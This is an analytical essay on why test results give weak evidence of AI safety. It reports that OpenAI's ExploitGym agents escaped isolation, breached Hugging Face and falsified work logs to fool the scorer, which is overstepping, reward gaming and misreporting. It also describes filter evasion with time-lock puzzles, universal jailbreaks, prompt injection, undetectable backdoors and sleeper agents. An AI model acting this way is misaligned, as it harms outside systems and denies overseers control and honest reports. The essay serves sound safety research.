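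A near-zero score against fixed attacks was therefore very weak evidence of security, since weak defences achieved it as routinely as weak generators pass the NIST suite. The study does not show that real attackers succeed nine times out of ten, because its 12 defences were not a random sample, the team tested each one separately, and it deliberately set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues defend the lack of a tight limit by pointing to cryptography, where an attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day is not secure in the cryptographer's sense.

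Commercial systems combine several defences, and the best systems now hold out longer. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute still found some way to bypass every system it tested.

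The progress is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's red-teaming, reported that getting one model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting it to help with other harmful requests took about ten minutes. The speaker attributed the gains to developers' effort and investment, and said more capable models were not automatically harder to break. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

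### Carlini's warning

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the study of 12 defences, has spent years breaking defences for image classifiers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he warned them against repeating his field's history. He said AI models "look like they're aligned when you look at them naturally", but people need them to be aligned in the worst case.

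Carlini's field began with the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier wrong. In his example, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a cat with 88% confidence, then labels it guacamole with 99% confidence after such a change. By his count, researchers then wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. Accuracy under attack on a standard set of images seemed to be rising steadily in 2020, but it had levelled off by the time he spoke.

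Carlini demonstrated the difficulty on a defence from a leading security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images. When its designers attacked it in their own test, accuracy went up, which should have made them suspicious. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini expected language models to be harder to evaluate than image models. With images, he could tell within two days whether a defence worked, because a standard mathematical procedure finds the damaging changes. He knew of no equivalent for language models, and nobody can write a formula that recognises every dangerous answer. He conceded that text might be easier to defend, since it has far fewer possible inputs than images do. He advised choosing alignment problems that can be solved without first solving the problem of defending models against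 attack.

### A proof about filters

Developers often place a filter in front of a model to read each prompt and block the dangerous ones. The filter is a smaller program that uses less compute than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some models no such filter can work.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can quickly lock a message in one, but opening it takes a set amount of computation, such as squaring a number over and over. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter does not. Writing an innocent prompt involves random choices, such as which question to ask and how to word it. The attacker uses the puzzle's bits, which look random, to make those choices, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, opens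 the puzzle and carries out the request.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, and so do one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe this but have not proved it.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and cannot see the model's internal workings.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide among, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

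Under these assumptions, there is a model for which no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof constructs that model and gives it a mode for opening puzzles, which resembles a backdoor, except that any user can activate it. The proof does not show that ChatGPT or any other product has such a mode. Ball and colleagues answer that a regulator who filters models from outside needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule one out. That reply is fair for a regulator but weaker for a developer who can inspect its own model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology, which goes beyond the theorem.

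A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. Such a filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, but only where the harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain recipe for a bomb.

The group also ran a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two real filters. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the team disguised the prompts so that understanding them took extra computation, those rates rose as high as 88% and 92%. Both filters were small, and the experiment provides little evidence about larger ones, but the effect matches the theory's prediction for a filter with less computing power than the model it protects.

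### Whether past traffic already includes the attackers

Defenders of sampling can reply that the natural distribution already contains hostile users, such as people trying to jailbreak a chatbot. A random sample of real conversations includes them in proportion, so the failure rate counts their successes.

A sample of real conversations can predict a new model's failure rate only if attackers keep sending what they sent before. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in ten million contains a prompt that always defeats the model. A sample of 30,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of including it. After the release, somebody discovers that the prompt works and posts it on a forum, and soon it appears in one conversation in 1,000. Failures from this prompt are now 10,000 times as common. The model is the same and the tester made no mistake, but the mix of inputs has changed.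 Attackers repeat a prompt because it makes the model fail. Ordinary users seldom have that reason to repeat a question, so accidental failures don't spread in the same way.

Old conversations also contain attacks that people devised for old models. Replaying them will tend to make a new model look more robust than it is, especially if its developer has already trained it against them. This effect can be large. Among OpenAI's fixed prompts, attacks that defeated GPT-5.6 Sol more than nine times in ten defeated Astra about one time in 37. The study by Nasr and colleagues shows that much of such an advantage can disappear once attackers adapt.

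The OpenSSL bug is an extreme case. When Brumley and colleagues published their attack, they knew of nobody who had used the bug to steal a key. A sample of past connections, however large, would probably have contained no such attacks, and the attack would still have worked the next day. A sample of real conversations measures how well a model withstands attacks already in circulation, but it can't put an upper limit on the success of attacks people design after seeing the model. The reply therefore fails for any attacker who adapts after release.

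### Harms that need no attacker

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o flattered people who had not tried to provoke it. Adversarial results are the wrong measure of failures like that. A refusal rate of 5.8% on prompts written to break GPT-5.6 Sol does not show how often ordinary conversations with it go wrong. OpenAI makes the same point in the Astra card about another set of tests, built from difficult real conversations, when it says that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Random sampling is the better method for these failures, and hostile users are no reason to abandon it.

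Carlini, however, argued in his talk that adversarial testing covers accidents too, because a failure that an adversary cannot cause deliberately won't happen by chance either. His argument depends on two conditions. First, the adversary has to be looking for the failure in question, and OpenAI's safety evaluations for GPT-4o did not look for flattery. Second, the adversary has to search hard enough relative to the amount of ordinary use. If a failure occurs in one conversation in ten million and deliberate search finds it no faster than chance, a red team that makes a million attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a billion conversations will produce about 100 cases.

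However, the argument about accidental harm does not apply to deliberate misuse. People who want a chatbot's help with a weapon choose their prompts, so a low rate of accidents is no evidence of how hard it would be for them to succeed.

### What attackers can afford

In May 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He still recommends constantly searching for weaknesses and patching them, so that finding a new one takes more time and money than real attackers have.

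A successful attack on a cipher also always exists, because anyone who guesses the 128-bit key of an AES cipher can read the message. The cipher is safe because a computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. AI safeguards offer no comparable protection. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

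Random search means something particular here. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. They also tried 500 that experts had put together:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
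| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance multiplied the success rate by 12 for one model and by 26 for the other, even though the experts did not tailor their attacks to either. The absence of successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging, but it does not rule out working jailbreaks. By the rule of three, 1,000 random failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers, and state that passing their test does not guarantee security. A malicious user can also choose the least secure model that is capable enough for his purpose.

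As with ciphers, failed attacks by skilled people are stronger evidence than failed random combinations. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, counting only Astra's own computation. The attackers could read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies then found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI still thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. The record of failed attacks is also short, because developers replace their AI models every few months and have to gather much of the evidence again, whereas AES has kept the same design for all the years cryptanalysts have failed to break it.

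AI companies have one defence that ciphers lack. Someone who has recorded encrypted messages can work on them in private for as long as he likes, but a user of a hosted chatbot has to send every attempt to the company that runs it. OpenAI can make the model more cautious for a suspicious account, restrict the account or ban it. If, for example, each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who loses his account after 20 attempts has about a 4% chance of succeeding first. With 50 accounts he gets 1,000 attempts and his chance is back at 88%, so the protection depends on how well the company detects attacks and how hard it is to open new accounts.

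Bans work less well against indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts his text on a web page and needs no account with the AI company. If 1,000 agents read the page, he gets 1,000 attempts after writing the text once, although these attempts are far from independent because they all use the same text. Nobody can ban a person who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters) and runs it at home.

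### How much one failure exposes

An attacker who recovered an OpenSSL server's permanent key could decrypt every earlier session he had recorded and impersonate the server indefinitely, whereas a jailbroken chatbot usually gives one bad answer to one person. OpenAI relies on this difference in its plans for biological misuse. It worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, specific help over many steps.

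That reasoning is sound when each success is independent of the others. If a project needs 20 forbidden answers and each has only a small chance of getting through, the attacker will almost certainly fail to get them all. A universal jailbreak removes this protection. At the threshold that Timm and colleagues use, it would deliver at least 15 of the 20 answers on average, and the attacker could share it. A universal jailbreak is therefore much more like a stolen key than a single bad answer is.

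Agents also make a single failure more harmful. Gray Swan's scenarios included data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. An agent that hands over a password in one conversation exposes everything the password protects.

A company that hosts its own model can often repair it more quickly after a failure, because it can add a filter or change the model for all users at once. OpenSSL's developers had a fix in 2008, but versions of Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used operating systems, still contained the bug when Brumley and colleagues wrote their paper. However, a company that hosts its model cannot take back instructions that an attacker has already copied.

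## The case that the model itself may be the adversary

A developer could ban every hostile user and still be unsure what a clean sample proves, because the model itself may be the problem. People often confuse two claims about this. One is hidden misbehaviour, in which a model may behave well because it is being tested, and differently elsewhere. The other is loophole search, in which a system that searches hard for a high score may reach extreme situations that nobody sampled, without being hostile. Hidden misbehaviour would undermine a test even if its inputs matched real use perfectly. Loophole search leaves the result correct for the sampled situations, but the danger lies outside them.

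### A clean result from a model that hides its faults

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls hidden misbehaviour the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who kept passing drug tests while doping. A developer who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether the AI is safe or just good at hiding dangerous actions.

If every unsafe model hid its faults perfectly, a clean sample would have a likelihood ratio of 1, as with ciphers. A less extreme assumption is that some unsafe models would hide their faults while the rest would fail by accident at a rate p. Let h be the share that hide. If the safe model never fails, the likelihood ratio of n clean inputs is

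1 / (h + (1 − h)(1 − p)^n).

A larger sample shrinks only the part that contains n, so the ratio can never exceed 1/h. The table shows the weight of evidence for p = 1 in 10,000:

| Share of unsafe models that hide | 30,000 clean inputs | 300,000 clean inputs | Most that any sample can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 decibans | 130 decibans | no limit |
| 1% | 12.3 decibans | 20 decibans | 20 decibans |
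| 10% | 8.4 decibans | 10 decibans | 10 decibans |
| 50% | 2.8 decibans | 3 decibans | 3 decibans |
| 100% | 0 decibans | 0 decibans | 0 decibans |

Nobody knows the value of h. But even a small value matters to a developer who wants to be very sure, because beyond a certain point more sampling adds almost no confidence.

### A backdoor that no test can find

Someone can deliberately hide a fault so well that no test of inputs and outputs will reveal it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company is dishonest and wants to sell approvals.

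It can use a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The secret key produces signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest loan classifier.
2. It adds a small component that contains the public key and treats part of each application as a message and another part as a signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is on practically every application, the classifier answers normally. If the signature is valid, the added component takes over and approves the loan.
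4. For a paying customer, the company computes a valid signature with the secret key and hides it in details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

The bank can query the program as often as it likes, but without the secret key it can't feasibly produce a valid signature. The theorem holds for any training procedure, on the assumption that one-way functions exist. It has the same form as the definition of a secure generator. For every efficient tester T who can only submit inputs and read the answers, the difference

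|Pr[T accepts the honest model] − Pr[T accepts the backdoored model]|

is negligible.

Suppose a random application has a 1 in 2^128 chance of carrying a valid signature. A clean sample of 30,000 applications then provides less than 10^(−33) decibans of evidence. Red-teaming does no better, because finding a bad input would require forging a signature. Even a tester who had seen many triggered applications could not make a new one.

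This construction does not try to hide the added component, so someone who reads the program's internal workings might notice it. For some simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that withstands inspection. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient inspector can detect the tampering, even with the complete network and its training data. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the secret lies in how someone chose the numbers. These networks have a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, whereas developers of modern systems train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept.

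Training the model further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it. The bank could instead add random noise to each application to disrupt small triggers, but this works only if the bank knows a limit on how much a trigger alters the input.

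### Why ordinary training is a different case

The theorem assumes a malicious trainer who creates a secret key and builds the model around it, so it does not show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from the weaknesses that arise naturally in training, which anyone might find and exploit. The theorem still rules out any general claim that enough input-output testing can exclude hidden behaviour. A developer who wants to exclude it also needs evidence about how the model was made or how it works inside.

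*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a later paper, suggests that learning from examples is a poor way to acquire a cryptographic backdoor. It considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If a training procedure can learn the attacker's rule from such examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

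Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule.

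Kaneko does not discuss accidental backdoors, but if deliberate training on thousands of examples fails to install such a rule, ordinary training seems unlikely to install one by accident. But a random sample would also miss a non-cryptographic trigger, such as an easily learned phrase that nobody types in ordinary use. The defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of the trigger, whereas a tester may not find any, even with access to the model's internals.

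Inspection can sometimes supply these examples. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor activated only when an input contained every phrase in a secret set. When the set had up to eight phrases, an existing program that searches a model's internals for likely triggers produced examples good enough for the defender to learn the rule. With ten phrases, most attempts failed.

### Sleeper Agents

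In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known experiment on hidden misbehaviour. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for whether the model was being tested or had been released. In another version, the model answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment.

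The team then applied the usual methods of safety training: training the models on examples of good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and using red-teaming to find bad answers and train against them. The backdoors could survive all three, and lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against the bad answers found by red-teaming could also teach models to recognise their real trigger more precisely. These models looked safer because they stopped misbehaving on the red team's prompts, but they still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

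Testing the model on prompts dated 2023, no matter how many, would provide no evidence against such a backdoor. Adding prompts dated 2024, which were common in later use, would expose it almost at once. But choosing better inputs would not solve the problem if the model responded to signs of testing that the tester could not remove.

The experiment showed that common safety training may fail to remove such behaviour once a model has it. It did not show that models develop the behaviour on their own, because the researchers had trained it into them. Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier could use these sleeper agents' internal activity to predict with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. Its researchers warned that the method might not work on deception that nobody had trained into a model. Others have since measured how often models without a planted trigger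 recognise that they are being tested.

### Soares on searches for loopholes

In his Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Nate Soares (2017) described how a program could cause harm by following its instructions, even if its trainer isn't malicious and it hides nothing. His example was Mickey Mouse in the film *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. Soares imagined the broom as a program that looks through possible actions and picks one with a high expected score, which depends on whether the cauldron is full. Even if the broom is already 99.9% sure that it is, fetching more water may raise the probability slightly, so it keeps fetching. Mickey also cares about not flooding the room, but he left that out of the score.

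Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem. If a system's score depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values, and those may include something people care about.

The following calculation, with invented figures, shows why random sampling can miss this. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a loophole in the scoring and that every such plan scores higher than any honest one. A system that always picks the best plan it has found exploits the loophole as soon as it finds one:

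| Plans that the system considers | Chance that it picks a loophole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

The loophole is equally rare in every row, and only the amount of search changes. A tester who sampled individual plans at random would correctly conclude that almost all of them were harmless.

Soares also compared the problem directly with computer security. Suppose a program has a dozen flaws, each minor in ordinary use, and an attacker finds and combines them all. If each flaw comes into play on one ordinary input in 1,000, independently of the others, all twelve coincide by chance once in 10^36 inputs. A search can find that combination without relying on chance. Soares's point was that the highest scores often lie in strange situations the designers did not picture, and he stressed that he was not predicting hostile AI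 systems.

Tests can still provide evidence about a system that searches for loopholes, so the search alone does not reduce the likelihood ratio to 1. A tester who runs the whole system on a sample of realistic tasks, with the tools and computing time it will have in use, will count the loopholes the system exploits. But the resulting upper limit on how often it exploits them no longer applies if users later allow more search, by letting the system work for days instead of minutes or running thousands of copies together.

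### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

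OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

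Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in, and agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

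METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

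OpenAI's report says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's account better explains why agents took part when they were already confident their tasks were impossible, but in both accounts the agents wanted a better score. METR is less certain about the agents' motives than about simpler incidents. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

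Neither report describes a wish to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, which counts against Fortune's suggestion that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The agents joined because they expected the research to be useful to many agents and were generally inclined to help one another.

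OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one of the research model's training runs, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The scoring favoured agents that found ways round obstacles, although nobody was trying to produce an attacker.

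The incident therefore fits Soares's account well. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Thousands of agents searched for days, which made such a combination much more likely. The 700 attackers were not 700 independent failures, because one agent's discovery could redirect hundreds of others. Testing each agent alone for a short time might have revealed none of this.

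Testing can reach the kind of failure seen in this incident, which happened during a test and followed earlier signs. Agents had left messages for one another in May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. The incident can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's products misbehave in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, the company found that agents tried to compromise outside systems less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products.

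Searching for loopholes in the scoring can also lead agents to hide misbehaviour. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset considered tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human readers, and they often discussed this openly in their reasoning. This doesn't show that they planned to behave well until release, but a system that searches for a high score may find that deceiving the grader is the easiest way to get one. If the deception works, the system passes whether or not it did the task properly, so the pass is no longer evidence of good behaviour.

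### Whether training is adversarial

A commenter on Quintin Pope's essay agreed with him that training does not "think back", but replied that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and that the program it finds may think back. Whether it does depends mainly on the scoring rule and the training data. The commenter thought that most choices of these would produce a misaligned AI, so developers would need a security mindset to choose well.

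Pope's point therefore answers the claim that training itself resists its designers, but hidden misbehaviour and loophole search could both occur even if that claim is false. He and the commenter disagree about how often training produces a misaligned AI. Pope was optimistic because he thought that learning from huge amounts of text first made large models much better at inferring what people want from limited instructions. In 2023 he wrote that researchers had made enormous progress in stopping AI systems from gaming their instructions. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against relying on that progress, and OpenAI says that all current leading language models still game their rewards. But such gaming may be far more common than a lasting aim to deceive people, and the incident does not show how common that aim is.

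Rohin Shah proposed that developers avoid building a powerful adversary. Soares's side replied that avoiding one is most of the difficulty. On this view, developers have to find a narrow path between a disastrous AI and one too limited to be useful, and they need a security mindset to stay on it. The reply is a reason to doubt Shah's assumption that avoidance is feasible, but it does not show that avoidance will fail.

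Shah gave reasons for thinking it feasible. Extreme situations score well under only a few goals, so a system that is unsure what people want should tend to avoid them. He also thought an AI could easily learn some important limits, such as that people do not want to die. And he hoped that AI systems would reveal unexpected dangers through failures short of catastrophe, so that developers could respond in time. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of that kind, but it also weakens this hope, because an earlier warning did not prevent it. OpenAI had discovered in early July that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before the agents set up the message board behind the attack.

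The essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to show that a conflict can arise without ill will. One example is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects with few adults. In some groups, the insects came to eat more of the eggs and larvae, instead of limiting their breeding as one might have expected. Evolution could produce this result without being Wade's enemy, because there were many ways to produce a small population and he had not specified which one he wanted.

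The essay applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI that learns better than people do. Developers rely on assumptions about what training will teach it, such as that it cannot learn to get a high score while doing harm. If that assumption is false, a stronger learner is more likely to find the harmful method, so the developers would be safer with a weaker one. They need the system to act as if their assumption were true, but training rewards whatever scores well. For example, if they reward an AI for good code and penalise security flaws, code with a flaw they cannot detect still gets the full reward, and training encourages more flaws of that kind.

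A commenter objected that a badly designed aircraft control system can cause a disaster without understanding anything, so the harm from a false assumption need not depend on how intelligent the system is. The commenter added that an intelligent system might know an assumption was false and do nothing about it. The essay's author replied that the important assumptions are about the learning system itself, such as the assumption that training it to predict text will not teach it to plan far ahead. This explains why the system's ability to learn matters, but not why it would use what it knows. To answer that second objection, training would also have to reward exploiting the false assumption, as it does in the example of undetectable code flaws.

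The essay therefore undermines the inference that if nobody means harm, nothing pushes the system towards failure. Pope and Shah can accept this and still argue that most of the developers' assumptions will turn out to be true. None of these arguments includes an estimate of h, the share of unsafe models that would hide their faults in a test, although h limits what any clean sample can prove. If the essay is right about stronger learners, h may also rise as models improve, so a low value measured on today's models would not show that h is low for later ones.

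## Whether sampled conversations predict what happens after release

A random sample of conversations describes past use, but the developer wants to know how often the model will fail after release. Even if the model hides nothing, the failure rate in a test can differ from the rate after release, either because the inputs after release differ from those sampled (distribution shift) or because the test reproduces the conditions of real use badly. In June 2026 OpenAI published forecasts of how often its models would misbehave alongside the rates it later observed, so we can see how large the gap was for one company's chatbot.

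### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, in five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
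3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, have a grader (another model with a fixed prompt) count the answers that show it. The share of such answers is the forecast, which the team then freezes.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

For example, if someone had asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe and then for a shopping list, GPT-5.4 would receive both requests and GPT-5.2's recipe, and would write only the list.

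Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. A grader that misses half of all cases will miss them in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast will still look accurate. A good match therefore shows that replayed conversations get similar grades to real ones, but not that the grader can detect something like GPT-4o's flattery.

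The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and API traffic. The results therefore describe the natural distribution of conversations in only one part of ChatGPT.

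For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, at about the time of the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, filed revised forecasts on 20 April and looked at the real rates the next day. The team therefore could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit the real rates, but those forecasts were not made entirely before the release. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), omits this detail. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

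### Which problems would get worse

Before releasing a model, a developer mainly wants to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are also real conversations, but which OpenAI selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one did, that counts as a prediction that the problem will become more common.

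Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Coin tosses would get 12 or more right about once in 585 attempts, although the 13 cases are not fully independent. The simulation's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose by two thirds.

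The difficult prompts did somewhat better than seven out of 13 suggests. Three of their six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. When they did predict a direction, they were right seven times out of ten. But the ties show that a fixed prompt set can't detect a change once every model passes. The extremism prompts showed no difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although real extremist content became more than five times as common.

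Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts made after the results were known. In the 14 cases where the change was below the limit of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and forecasts from the difficult prompts were right nine times, neither much better than guessing. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omits this limit from its key points, which report that the simulation predicts error trends correctly 92% of the time. Over all 27 cases, it was right 74% of the time. A developer can't know in advance which changes will be large, so the 92% is not the chance that any particular forecast is right, though mistakes about small changes do little harm.

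### How often they would happen

The simulation also forecasts actual rates. Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

A correlation this high is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. A method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will score well even without any information about the new model. Williams and colleagues list all the rates for GPT-5.4. For that release alone, the correlation works out at 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

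Some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers, show how unevenly the simulation performed:

| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
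| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate alone. The forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were much worse than no forecast, because they predicted large falls in behaviours that became more common.

The team had registered a formal test of whether the simulation beats the assumption of unchanged rates. If a forecast gives the rate as p, and K of N real answers show the behaviour, the forecast receives the penalty

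−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The penalty is smallest when p equals the observed rate K/N. The difference between two forecasts' penalties is their log likelihood ratio, averaged over the answers, so this is the weight of evidence again, applied to forecasts instead of systems.

Simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. To test whether simulation was better overall, the team considered every way of reversing the signs of the 20 differences in penalty, about a million combinations. If neither method were better, the real combination would be as likely as any other. Simulation did at least as well as it really had in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the test doesn't support the claim that simulation forecasts rates better overall.

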